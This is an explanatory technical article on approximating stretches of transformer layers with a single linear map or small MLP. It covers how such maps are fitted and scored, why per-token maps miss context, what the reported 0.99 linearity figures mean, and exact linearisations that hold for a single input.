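# Replacing several transformer layers with one linear map or MLP: for which tokens it works and what it shows about depth

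## What a stack of transformer layers does to one token

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a sequence of layers. After the last layer, it converts each vector into a probability for every possible next token. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36. The layers in a model usually have the same structure but different weights.

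For some tokens and some stretches of layers, a single matrix or small network gives nearly the same result as the layers themselves. Researchers use such replacements to make models smaller, to extract a prediction from the middle of a model, and to study what the layers compute. If one matrix can replace eight layers, it is unclear what the model gained from having eight.

### One token through one layer

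Each token has a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state. Let hₗ be the hidden state that enters layer l. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer as four steps:

aₗ = Attention(Norm(hₗ))

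h′ₗ = hₗ + aₗ

mₗ = MLP(Norm(h′ₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = h′ₗ + mₗ

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention then brings in information from other tokens. Let x be the current token's rescaled vector, and let the xⱼ be the rescaled vectors of all tokens up to and including the current one. An attention head multiplies each xⱼ by a learned matrix V to get a value vector. It also gives each xⱼ a weight wⱼ, which is large when the dot product of Qx and Kxⱼ is large, where Q and K are also learned matrices. The weights are positive and sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, then multiplies the result by another matrix O, so its output is O(Σⱼ wⱼVxⱼ). A layer runs many heads in parallel (32 in Qwen3-8B) and adds up their outputs.

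The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector independently of the others. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it, typically by a factor of four, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that restores the original width.

What the layer adds in total, the layer update, is uₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ = aₗ + mₗ. A stack of n layers therefore gives

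hₙ = h₀ + u₀ + u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁

where h₀ is the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start. The plain sum can mislead, because each update depends on the state that all the earlier updates have produced. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares a transformer to a straight-line program, in which every step has access to the results of all the steps before it.

GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models, depart from these equations by computing attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, but the formula for the layer update still holds. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes architectures that replace the plain addition with richer ways of mixing the outputs of different layers, so the difference between successive states may not equal what one layer computed.

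### Why a purely linear stack gains nothing from depth

A linear map is multiplication by a fixed matrix, with or without an added constant vector. Apply one such map and then another, and the result is again a linear map:

B(Ax + a) + b = (BA)x + (Ba + b)

Forty linear layers would equal one matrix that could be computed in advance. The additions to the residual stream do not change this, since x + Ax = (I + A)x, where I is the identity matrix. *ReplaceMe* (2025), a compression method, uses the same algebra. It fits a matrix to replace the removed layers, then multiplies that matrix into the MLP weights of the layer before the gap, so the shortened model needs no extra part.

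If the linear layers also treated every token separately, without attention, the model could at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". However many layers it had, it could do no better than the zero-layer transformer that Elhage and colleagues consider, which turns a token into a vector and the vector straight into a prediction.

Three operations keep a real transformer from collapsing in this way. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) gives a formula for each.

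- Normalisation computes x/√var(x). The divisor depends on the input, so doubling x leaves the output unchanged, whereas a matrix would double it.
- The MLP's activation bends its input. In the common SwiGLU form the MLP computes Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx, where Swish(u) = u · sigmoid(u) and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Two transformed copies of the input thus multiply each other.
- Attention weights come from the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum. The value vectors are linear in the input, but the weights that average them change with the input too.

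Golden froze all three at the values they took for one prompt. The resulting linear system reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, but it holds only for that prompt and contains a separate matrix for every token in it. Being linear and being per-token are thus different restrictions. Golden's system is linear but uses all tokens, an MLP uses one token but is nonlinear, and a single matrix applied to a single hidden state is both linear and per-token.

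The formulas do not show how nonlinear a trained layer is on real text. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best linear map to each MLP in three small twelve-layer models. In GPT-2, the linear fit predicted 99.6% of the variance in one MLP's output and 22% in another's. Pythia-160m has the same width, number of layers and activation function as GPT-2, but the linear fit predicted only 45% of the variance for its second-layer MLP, compared with 95% for GPT-2's. Training seems to affect how linear an MLP is more than architecture does, so one has to measure each stretch of layers in each model.

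### What a map without attention can reproduce

A per-token map takes a token's hidden state at one layer and returns its hidden state at a later layer, without using any other token. In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues fitted such maps between any two layers of GPT-2 and BERT and called them non-contextual. The token receives no information from the rest of the text in the layers that the map skips.

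This limits how accurate a per-token map can be, whatever its size. Suppose a token has the same hidden state at layer i in two contexts but different hidden states at layer j, because attention in the layers between added different information. A per-token map must return the same output for both. Under squared error, its best output is the average of the layer-j states over all contexts that share that layer-i state. The map can succeed only where the layer-i state already contains the relevant context, or where the context makes little difference.

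In mental arithmetic, the last token can get the context it needs by the middle layers. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, gave Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, sums of three numbers to answer in one token. For the first fifteen layers, they replaced each token's state with an average over other sums containing that token, which removed information about the other numbers. They let the last token attend to all the others in the next two layers, but only to itself and the first token of the text in the remaining fifteen. The restricted model still answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right, but only 71% for multiplication of two numbers.

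Attention to the first token was indispensable, but it does not bring in the operands, because what a component computes at the first position does not depend on the rest of the input (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024). For prompts of one fixed layout, the last fifteen layers in this experiment therefore act as a per-token map. They are still fifteen layers of nonlinear computation, and the experiment does not show whether anything smaller could replace them.

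Copying a name from the prompt, by contrast, depends on attention in later layers. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions such as who the user's friend is, with the name given earlier in the prompt. They let the model access the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the layers, but it did with windows in the second half, and the best 12-layer window came close to full success. Replacing the second half of the layers with a per-token map would therefore leave the last token without the name needed for the answer.

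So we can't assume that late layers are safe to replace, although an earlier result suggested they might be. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the states of earlier tokens with random vectors in the final 30–50% of the layers. Across four models and four tasks, this often did little damage, but not always. The pattern will fail on a task that leaves the needed fact at its original position until late in the model.

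### The possible replacements, from simplest to richest

A replacement for a run of layers maps the hidden state h before the run to the state after it. Most of the research uses one of four forms. The last column gives the number of parameters to fit when a hidden state has 4,096 entries.

| Replacement | Formula | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the state unchanged | h → h | 0 |
| Add a constant | h → h + c | 4,096 |
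| Apply one matrix | h → Ah + b | about 17 million |
| Apply one MLP | h → h + D·σ(Uh) | about 134 million at the usual fourfold width |

Skipping the layers leaves the state unchanged, which can be a good approximation of their output. Each layer adds to the state instead of overwriting it, so if the updates are small, the state after the skipped layers resembles the state before them. This can also make layers look more linear than they are. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found a near-perfect linear relation between the states of adjacent layers, with a similarity score of 0.99. The relation weakened when they subtracted the part of the state carried over from the previous layer.

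Adding a constant in place of the layers preserves whatever they contribute regardless of the input. The constant is usually the average update, but it can also be chosen to do the least damage. The result can be very different from skipping the layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces one prediction in which an attention layer has an output component that acts much like a constant. Removing the layer's other output components lowered the probability of the predicted token only from 0.547 to 0.498, while removing the constant-like one essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because later parts of the model rely on it to keep their inputs at the usual size. In the previous attention layer, keeping only the constant-like component left a probability below 0.001, so that layer was contributing something specific to the input.

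One matrix can also rotate, stretch and recombine what the state already contains. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared skipping layers with replacing them by fitted matrices, testing every way of removing up to six pairs of layers from Llama-3.1-8B. The intact model had a perplexity of 13.7 (the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better). With twelve of the 32 layers removed, the lowest perplexity was 84.2 with skipping and 35.1 when a fitted matrix replaced each run of removed layers. The matrices prevented most of the increase in perplexity, but it was still more than twice that of the intact model.

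An MLP is nonlinear, so it can treat different kinds of state differently, which helps most where a linear map fits badly. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) fitted linear maps and small MLPs to single layers, with a separate map for each small neighbourhood of similar states. Where the error was low, the linear maps were more accurate, with a relative error of 0.18 against 0.26 for the MLPs. Where it was high, the MLPs predicted the states slightly better (0.57 against 0.62 for the linear maps) and disturbed the model's predictions about a third as much. The extra flexibility of an MLP doesn't guarantee a better fit, and it can't supply missing context.

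It also matters whether the replacement applies to every token or only to some. A single map used at every position has to suit names, commas and the first token of the text, and a good average can hide a few bad failures. In Yoo's experiments, the tokens with the largest errors tended to be those whose replacement changed the output most. One could instead replace the layers only for tokens that a simple map handles well and run the full layers for the others. But as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz note, each layer uses a token's state both for that token and for the attention of later tokens. A token that skips eight layers has no states of its own in them, so the designer has to decide what later tokens will attend to there.

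### Depth as a number of sequential steps

Within a single pass, information moves only upward through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. Csordás and colleagues ask whether models use those steps to build new results from earlier ones, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

The induction head is the standard example of layers building on earlier layers' results. Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. A head in one layer adds to the state of "Obama" the information that "Barack" came before it. At the second "Barack", a head in a later layer uses that information to find "Obama" and raise its probability as the next token. The later head needs the earlier head's result, and Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. On the other view, the model forms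 a rough prediction early and each layer improves it a little. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes depth as mainly setting how many refinement steps the model applies to a shared state.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, offer an exact test for two layers. Let gᵢ(h) and gⱼ(h) be the updates that an earlier and a later layer compute from a state h. The dependence between them is

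δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

If δ is zero, the later layer would have added the same update without the earlier one, and the two could run in parallel. In seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, neighbouring layers were clearly not independent. Their δ was typically 0.52 to 0.80 times the size of the later layer's update, up from 0.30 to 0.43 at the start of training or the earliest available checkpoint.

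Layers that depend on each other can still have a simple replacement. Suppose both updates are linear, gᵢ(h) = Gᵢh and gⱼ(h) = Gⱼh. Then δ = GⱼGᵢh, which is generally not zero, but the single matrix I + Gᵢ + Gⱼ + GⱼGᵢ reproduces the pair exactly. One matrix is not always enough, even when the layers are independent. Two independent MLPs add up to h + gᵢ(h) + gⱼ(h), which may be strongly nonlinear, though one MLP of their combined width can compute it exactly. A wide MLP may also fit a computation that the original layers carried out in sequence, so we can't tell from a good fit alone whether the layers were independent.

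## How a replacement map is fitted and scored

To fit a replacement map, researchers run the intact model on ordinary text and record each token's hidden state just before the layers being replaced (x) and just after them (y). They fit the map to turn each x into something close to its y, then test it on text not used for fitting.

Yom Din and colleagues ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a 48-layer GPT-2 whose hidden states have 1,600 entries. They picked one token at random from each sentence and saved its hidden state at every layer, which gave them training pairs for a map from any layer to any later one. They kept another 3,000 sentences for testing.

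### Solving for the matrix

The best linear map Ax + b has an exact formula, so it needs no gradient training. The usual aim is to minimise the squared error over all pairs, often with a penalty on large matrix entries:

Σᵢ ‖Axᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ > 0 it is ridge regression. If x̄ and ȳ are the average input and output, the solution is

A = [Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ] [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹

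b = ȳ − Ax̄

The first bracket measures how each output entry varies with each input entry, and the inverse corrects for input entries that vary together. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) uses this solution without the penalty to replace attention sublayers and whole layers.

The penalty can help because hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. At the input of one GPT-2 MLP, Whipp found about 3 × 10⁷ times more variance along the widest direction than along the narrowest. In the narrow directions, sampling noise can produce huge matrix entries. If the squared deviations along a direction sum to s², ridge regression multiplies the least-squares solution there by s²/(s² + λ), which shrinks the solution in narrow directions and barely changes it in wide ones. With plenty of data, the penalty matters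 little. When *ReplaceMe* replaced a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers, raising λ from 0 to 1,000 only lowered perplexity from 21.2 to 20.8.

The same uneven spread makes gradient training slow. After 3,000 training steps, Whipp's linear map for GPT-2's second MLP had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact solution scored 0.95. Gradient training would have needed roughly 50,000 steps to match it. Comparing an undertrained linear map with a small MLP therefore overstates how much the nonlinearity helps.

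One can fit the map to the later state y or to the update y − x. Under ordinary least squares the choice makes no difference, because the matrix for the state is the matrix for the update plus the identity. The choice matters under ridge regression, because a heavy penalty pushes a map fitted to states towards returning the average state for every token, and a map fitted to updates towards adding the average update to x. The second is usually a much better guess when data are scarce.

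The map can also be fitted with an objective other than squared error. *ReplaceMe* minimised the angle between the predicted and true vectors, which has no closed-form solution and requires gradient training. The resulting map damaged the model less than the least-squares map did, with a perplexity of 15.9 after replacement against 21.2, even though the least-squares map had the smallest squared error.

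### How much text the fit needs

*ReplaceMe* gives d² tokens as the amount for a reliable fit, where d is the width of the hidden states. That is one token per matrix entry, or almost 17 million tokens for Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096. Each token supplies d output values, so d tokens are enough to determine the matrix. How many more are needed depends on how many it takes to average out the noise.

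Regression theory gives a rough estimate of how many tokens are needed to fit a linear map. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and part of the output is noise that no linear map can predict. If a map with d input dimensions is fitted on N tokens, its error on new text exceeds that of the best possible linear map by a fraction of about d/(N − d). That is 100% with two tokens per dimension, 11% with ten and 1% with a hundred, or about 410,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. Real text needs more because neighbouring tokens share context and so aren't independent.

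An overfitted map scores better on the tokens it was fitted to than on new ones. With d tokens or fewer, least squares can normally reproduce every training pair exactly, even if the outputs are random. With 2d tokens, it still explains about half the variance of pure noise. Error on new text is worst when the number of fitted tokens, N, is close to d. It can fall again when N is below d, provided one picks the matrix with the smallest norm among those that fit. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derive this "double descent" in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

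In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) worked close to this limit, fitting maps for Mistral 7B's 4,096-wide states to 8,192 calibration tokens and computing R² on the same tokens. The ridge penalty must have prevented the worst overfitting, since R² was only 0.17 for the first layer's update, but the 0.93 for the last layer may still be too high. Salfati's test on held-out text is better evidence. Replacing the last layer with its map raised perplexity there by 1.71.

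On held-out text, R² can fall below zero, which means that the map predicts worse than the average output would. Whipp found median scores of −0.02 and −0.21 for individual output entries in two MLPs of TinyLlama-1.1B, and took this as a sign that the MLPs resist linear replacement. That may well be true, but a linear map can score zero by always returning the average, so the negative values also suggest that the maps were fitted on too little data for a width of 2,048.

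More text can also help by adding training steps. In *ReplaceMe*, going from 1,000 to 8,000 text samples cut perplexity from 25.0 to 15.9 but left task accuracy at 0.63. Even the smaller set held around a million tokens, or 250 per dimension, so noise in the fit should already have been small. These maps came from gradient training with a fixed number of passes over the data, so eight times the data meant eight times the training steps, which could account for much of the improvement in perplexity.

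### Scores that compare vectors

Let ŷᵢ be the map's prediction for token i. Four scores are common:

| Score | Formula | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 − Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖² | 1 |
| Relative error | average of ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖ / ‖yᵢ‖ | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | average of ŷᵢ·yᵢ / (‖ŷᵢ‖‖yᵢ‖) | 1 |
| Linearity score | R² of the best linear map, on the tokens used to fit it | 1 |

R² adds up the squared errors and the squared deviations from the mean over all tokens before dividing one total by the other, so tokens whose outputs are far from the mean count most. Relative error and cosine similarity weight every token equally, and cosine similarity ignores vector length. These scores can rank layers in opposite orders. Whipp's linear map had an R² of 0.95 and a cosine similarity of 0.65 for GPT-2's second MLP, compared with 0.74 and 0.85 for the eleventh.

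The score also depends on whether the formula subtracts the average output. Salfati's R² does not, so predicting the constant part of an update raises a map's score. This may be one reason Salfati found an R² of about 0.95 in every GPT-2 layer he reports, while Whipp's scores for GPT-2's MLPs ranged from 0.22 to 0.996. Salfati also fitted whole layers, while Whipp fitted only their MLPs, and only Whipp scored the maps on held-out tokens.

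### Where the figure of 0.99 comes from

The best-known claim that transformers are nearly linear comes from *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, which Razzhigaev and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2024. They took the hidden states of many tokens at two adjacent layers, subtracted the averages, and stacked the vectors into matrices X and Y. They then divided each matrix by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get X̃ and Ỹ, and defined

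linearity score = 1 − min_A ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

This score generalises Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections, to any matrix A. Because Ỹ has size one, the score equals the R² of the best linear map. The formula fits A to the same tokens it scores, so with too few tokens the score would be high for any layer.

Linearity scores were close to 1 in every decoder that Razzhigaev and colleagues tested, including models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. The researchers attribute this partly to the small size of each layer's update, and linearity dropped significantly when they scored the updates alone.

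In some layers of OPT-1.3B, most tokens also had small errors while a few had very large ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing that greatly affects the model's behaviour. They did not test this, but if they are right, the average score describes the tokens where the layers matter least.

They then followed the score through training. The linearity of the full states gradually fell during pretraining in all the models they examined. During fine-tuning, the linearity of the updates rose for all seven models on all four tasks. Three were reading and inference tasks, and the fourth was reward modelling, which trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer. The increases ranged from 0.004 for GPT-2 on one task to 0.38 for OPT-1.3B on another. The two trends concern different quantities, although the paper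 presents them as opposites. The linearity of the states could have fallen because updates grew larger relative to the state during pretraining.

In a final experiment they trained two small models, with 150 million and 650 million parameters, on simple stories and textbooks. They added a term to the loss that pulled the states of adjacent layers towards the same direction:

λ Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁))

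With this added term, the layers' updates became less linear, although one might expect the opposite. The larger model's average on the SuperGLUE language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1, and GPT-4's average rating of its stories rose from 5.4 to 6.1. The smaller model improved from 41.1 to 42.8 and from 4.9 to 5.4 on the same two measures. Razzhigaev and colleagues guess that a model forced to keep its states similar compensates with more nonlinear processing. The experiment does not show that lower linearity caused the improvement, because the added term could have helped in other ways.

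### Why a small update guarantees a high score

Suppose a layer adds an update u to a state x. Let u be a tenth as long as x, after subtracting averages, and let no linear map of x predict any part of it. If x has variance 1, then u has variance 0.01, and since the two are uncorrelated their sum has variance 1.01. The best linear map returns x and misses u entirely, so its score on the next state is

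R² = 1 − 0.01/1.01 = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99

The same map scores 0 on the update u. Predicting u perfectly would raise its score on the state only from 0.99 to 1, so the full range from predicting nothing about the layer's update to predicting it exactly fits between those two scores.

If ten such layers have updates that are also uncorrelated with one another, the best map for any single layer still scores at least 0.99, but the best map across all ten scores 1/(1 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91. Across forty layers, it would score 0.71. In each case the best matrix is the identity, so the map captures nothing about what the layers do, and skipping them would give exactly the same score.

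Trained layers are more predictable than this. Salfati's update scores for Mistral 7B rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.58 in the sixteenth and 0.93 in the last, so a matrix captures much of what some layers add. A score on full states can't distinguish these cases, and only a score on the updates shows how well the map approximates the layers.

### When a few dimensions decide the score

Even when computed on updates, R² weights each entry of the vector by its variance. GPT-2's third MLP is an extreme case. Its linear fit has an R² of 0.996, but Whipp found that the median output entry had an R² of only 0.16, and that a rank-one matrix, whose outputs all lie along a single line, reached 90% of the full score. The first MLP of Pythia-160m had a lower overall R² of 0.92, but its median entry scored 0.89, and reaching 90% of its full score took a rank-376 matrix. Pythia's MLP is therefore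 close to linear in most of its output, while GPT-2's is close to linear mainly in one dominant direction.

A few tokens can inflate the score in the same way, for example, when the first token of every text has a very large and nearly constant state.

Some scores instead give each direction equal weight. Yom Din and colleagues compute R² separately for each entry and average the results. Erdogan and colleagues rank attention sublayers with canonical correlations ρᵢ, which measure how closely the best-matched directions of input and output vary together. They prove that the normalised error, 1 − R², is at most the sum of 1 − ρᵢ² over all directions. With thousands of directions, this sum can be far above 1, but the true error of the best linear map never exceeds 1. The sum is therefore more useful for ranking layers than for estimating their error.

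Low-variance directions can strongly affect a model's predictions. After GPT-2's fourth layer, Salfati found 90% of the variance in 2 of the 768 dimensions. He then projected the states in the fourth to ninth layers onto their highest-variance directions. Keeping about 95% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 99.9% (an R² of 0.999) still tripled it to 145.

### Scores that run the altered model

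The direct way to find out whether an error matters is to put the map in the model, run the remaining layers and look at the predictions. Let p be the intact model's probabilities for the next token and q those of the altered model. The KL divergence is

KL = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary. Researchers average it over many positions, and it is zero only if the predictions are identical. A simpler measure is the share of positions where the two models rank the same token first.

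Perplexity compares the altered model with the actual text, not with the intact model. It can stay the same while many predictions change, if some get better and others worse. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports the loss on a scale from 0 to 1:

loss recovered = (L_mean − L_map) / (L_mean − L_intact)

Here L_mean is the loss when the average vector replaces the states at that layer. A map can score high and still do real damage. If using the average vector raises the loss by 10 units, a map that recovers 98% of that increase still raises the loss by 0.2, which increases perplexity by 22%.

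Task accuracy is the least sensitive of these measures, because an answer counts as correct as long as it scores higher than the other options. When *ReplaceMe* removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers without replacing them, average accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.58, and adding a fitted matrix raised it only to 0.62. The matrix made a far larger difference to perplexity on predicting a passage's last word, which rose from 3 to 2,217 without it and to 21 with it.

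Vector error poorly predicts any of these effects. In llama-160m, a small model with the LLaMA architecture, Whipp's linear map for the first MLP had an R² of 0.96, but using it in the model raised perplexity by 76 from a baseline of about 41. The map for GPT-2's first MLP had a lower R², 0.79, but raised perplexity by only 2.6 from a baseline of about 64. In llama-160m, adding products of input features to the map raised R² by just 0.002 but reduced the perplexity increase from 76 to 43.

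The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that errors from sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned features, changed the next-token probabilities much more than random errors of equal length did. The difference generally shrank, though not equally in every layer, when the random errors followed the directions in which real states vary. Noise spread evenly over all directions is therefore too harsh a standard for a replacement map, because the map's errors can look unusually damaging by comparison even when they do about as much harm as random errors that vary as real states do.

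An average over tokens can hide damage too. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced single MLPs with matrices and recorded how much each token's loss changed. Most changes were close to zero, and a small fraction of tokens suffered most of the harm. Suppose that 99% of tokens are unaffected and loss rises by 2 nats on the other 1%, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of about seven. Average loss then rises by only 0.02 nats, and perplexity by 2%. Balogh found perplexity increases of about that size for the middle MLPs of GPT-2 Medium, so perplexity should be reported together with the spread of per-token losses.

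### Comparisons that make a result convincing

A map can score well because the layers did little to begin with, so a result needs the same score for skipping them. Erdogan and colleagues compared linear replacement with removal in Mistral-7B, whose average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 70.2 when intact:

| Part of Mistral-7B | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with linear maps |
|---|---|---|
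| 8 attention sublayers | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| 12 attention sublayers | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 8 whole layers | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| 12 whole layers | 37.3 | 49.4 |

Removing eight attention sublayers lowers the score by less than a point, so replacing eight with linear maps is not an impressive result. The maps help much more when they replace twelve whole layers, though the model still loses over 20 points. The removal and replacement methods choose layers by different rules, so part of each gap between them may come from that choice. A cleaner test would compare removing and replacing the same layers.

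Adding the average output is another baseline, but it isn't always stronger than skipping. Salfati found that skipping Mistral 7B's last MLP raised perplexity by 3.05, while substituting its average output raised it by 4.51.

If researchers train the altered model further, they need to train the intact one as well for a fair comparison. Whipp gave GPT-2 a linear second MLP, and after a short round of training on Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 6.9 lower than the original model's. The same training with the original MLP lowered perplexity by 20.7. Balogh fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium with four linear MLPs and got 10.2% lower perplexity than the original, but ordinary fine-tuning of the intact model lowered it by 14.8%. Only a version that kept the full MLP for some tokens did better, with a 17.3% reduction.

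The held-out text should come from separate passages, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Whipp split the text into five contiguous blocks and tested on each in turn, and the scores varied by 0.024 on average and by up to 0.062. Testing on a different kind of text is harder. Whipp refitted the maps on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles and found nearly the same pattern of linear and nonlinear MLPs. Because the maps were refitted, this shows that the pattern is stable, but not that one fixed matrix works on every kind of text. Yom Din and colleagues tested matrices fitted on Wikipedia on news, and the reverse. Agreement with GPT-2's top prediction fell by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other, while for BERT it hardly changed.

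A map that works as the only replacement in a model may fail alongside others because their errors compound. The combined effect of several replacements therefore has to be measured by running the model with all of them in place.

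## Linear maps that hold for a single input

The maps described so far use one matrix for many tokens, and they fit some layers badly. Golden's frozen system reproduces an entire language model almost exactly, but it needs new matrices for every new text, so it doesn't show that one matrix can replace a layer for many tokens.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the published version of that work, starts from a shared property of the operations in a transformer. Each can be written as A(x)x, an input-dependent matrix times the input. If x\* is the actual input, one can compute A(x\*) once and then treat it as a constant. A SwiGLU MLP, for example, becomes D[Swish(Wx\*) ⊗ Zx], where the gate Swish(Wx\*) is fixed and D is the matrix that restores the original width. With the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation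 fixed in the same way, the whole model reduces to

y\* = Σᵢ Jᵢxᵢ\*

Here xᵢ\* is the vector that the model looks up for the i-th token, and y\* is the output vector from which it computes the next-token probabilities. Golden obtains each matrix Jᵢ by differentiating the model's output while holding the frozen quantities constant. The method requires linear layers with no added constants, as in many open models.

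The relative error was 10⁻³ in half precision, 10⁻⁶ in single precision (the figure given earlier) and around 10⁻¹⁴ in double precision, so it is essentially rounding error. Golden tested Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and also Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. For an eight-token text in Llama 3.2 3B, reproducing one vector of 3,072 numbers takes eight 3,072 by 3,072 matrices, which contain about 75 million numbers in total.

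Golden then split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, ranked by how strongly the matrix maps one to the other. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest input directions resembled the vectors for words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions corresponded to possible next words, such as "most" and "first".

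A few directions dominated these matrices. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, which is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

The matrices also contain information about the text they were computed from. In a pilot experiment, Golden computed them at a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the token vectors of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's hidden states. The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is useful for steering a model, but a replacement map has to return the right state for the new text, without content from the old one.

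### Three different slopes

The activation function Swish, x · sigmoid(x), also called SiLU, shows the difference with ordinary numbers. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.881 gives the line 0.881x, which is exact at x = 2. At x = 1, the line gives 0.881, but Swish gives 0.731.

The ordinary derivative at x = 2 is larger, about 1.09:

sigmoid(2) + 2 · sigmoid(2) · (1 − sigmoid(2)) ≈ 0.881 + 0.210

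The second term comes from the sigmoid rising with x, which freezing ignores. Multiplying the derivative by the input gives 2.18, but the true output is 1.762. This is also why Golden found that a model's ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, did not reproduce the output when multiplied by the input.

The derivative predicts small changes better than the frozen line does. At x = 2.1, the tangent line 1.762 + 1.09(x − 2) is off by about 0.0002, and the frozen line by 0.02. Similarly, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a real layer's Jacobian predicted the layer's response to small perturbations with about 5% error.

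Fitting one line to many inputs by least squares gives a third slope, which is exactly 0.5 when the inputs come from a standard normal distribution.

| Linear map | What it matches | Slope for SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen matrix | The output at one input | 0.881 at x = 2 |
| Jacobian | Small changes around one input | 1.09 at x = 2 |
| Best single matrix | Outputs over many inputs, as closely as possible | 0.5 for standard normal inputs |

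The frozen matrix is not unique. In a SwiGLU MLP, Golden freezes Swish(Wx), so x passes through Z. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid in Swish instead, so that x passes through W, would give an equally exact output, but the matrix and its singular vectors would generally differ.

In fact, an exact matrix exists for any function f at any single nonzero input x\*:

M = f(x\*)x\*ᵀ / ‖x\*‖²

M has rank one, and multiplying it by x\* gives f(x\*) however nonlinear f is. So the fact that a matrix is exact or has low rank at one input is not evidence that the function is close to linear. Golden's matrices are more informative than M because they follow the computation in the model's own attention heads and MLPs.

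### When the average Jacobian is the best single matrix

A Jacobian is specific to one input, but researchers can average Jacobians over many inputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) averages them over 1,000 prompts and uses the result in place of all the layers after a given one. Other researchers have averaged them over examples of one factual relation, such as the relation between countries and their capitals. Such an average is the best linear map under one condition.

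Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give the derivation. Let f be the function from an earlier state h to a later one, J_f its Jacobian, and p the probability density of h. If f is smooth and does not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h)s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

If h is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, then s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and so

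E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h)Σ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the least-squares matrix. The equation is Stein's lemma, and it holds even if f is strongly nonlinear. For SiLU with standard normal inputs, the average derivative is 0.5. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) uses the same assumption of normal inputs to derive formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to an MLP.

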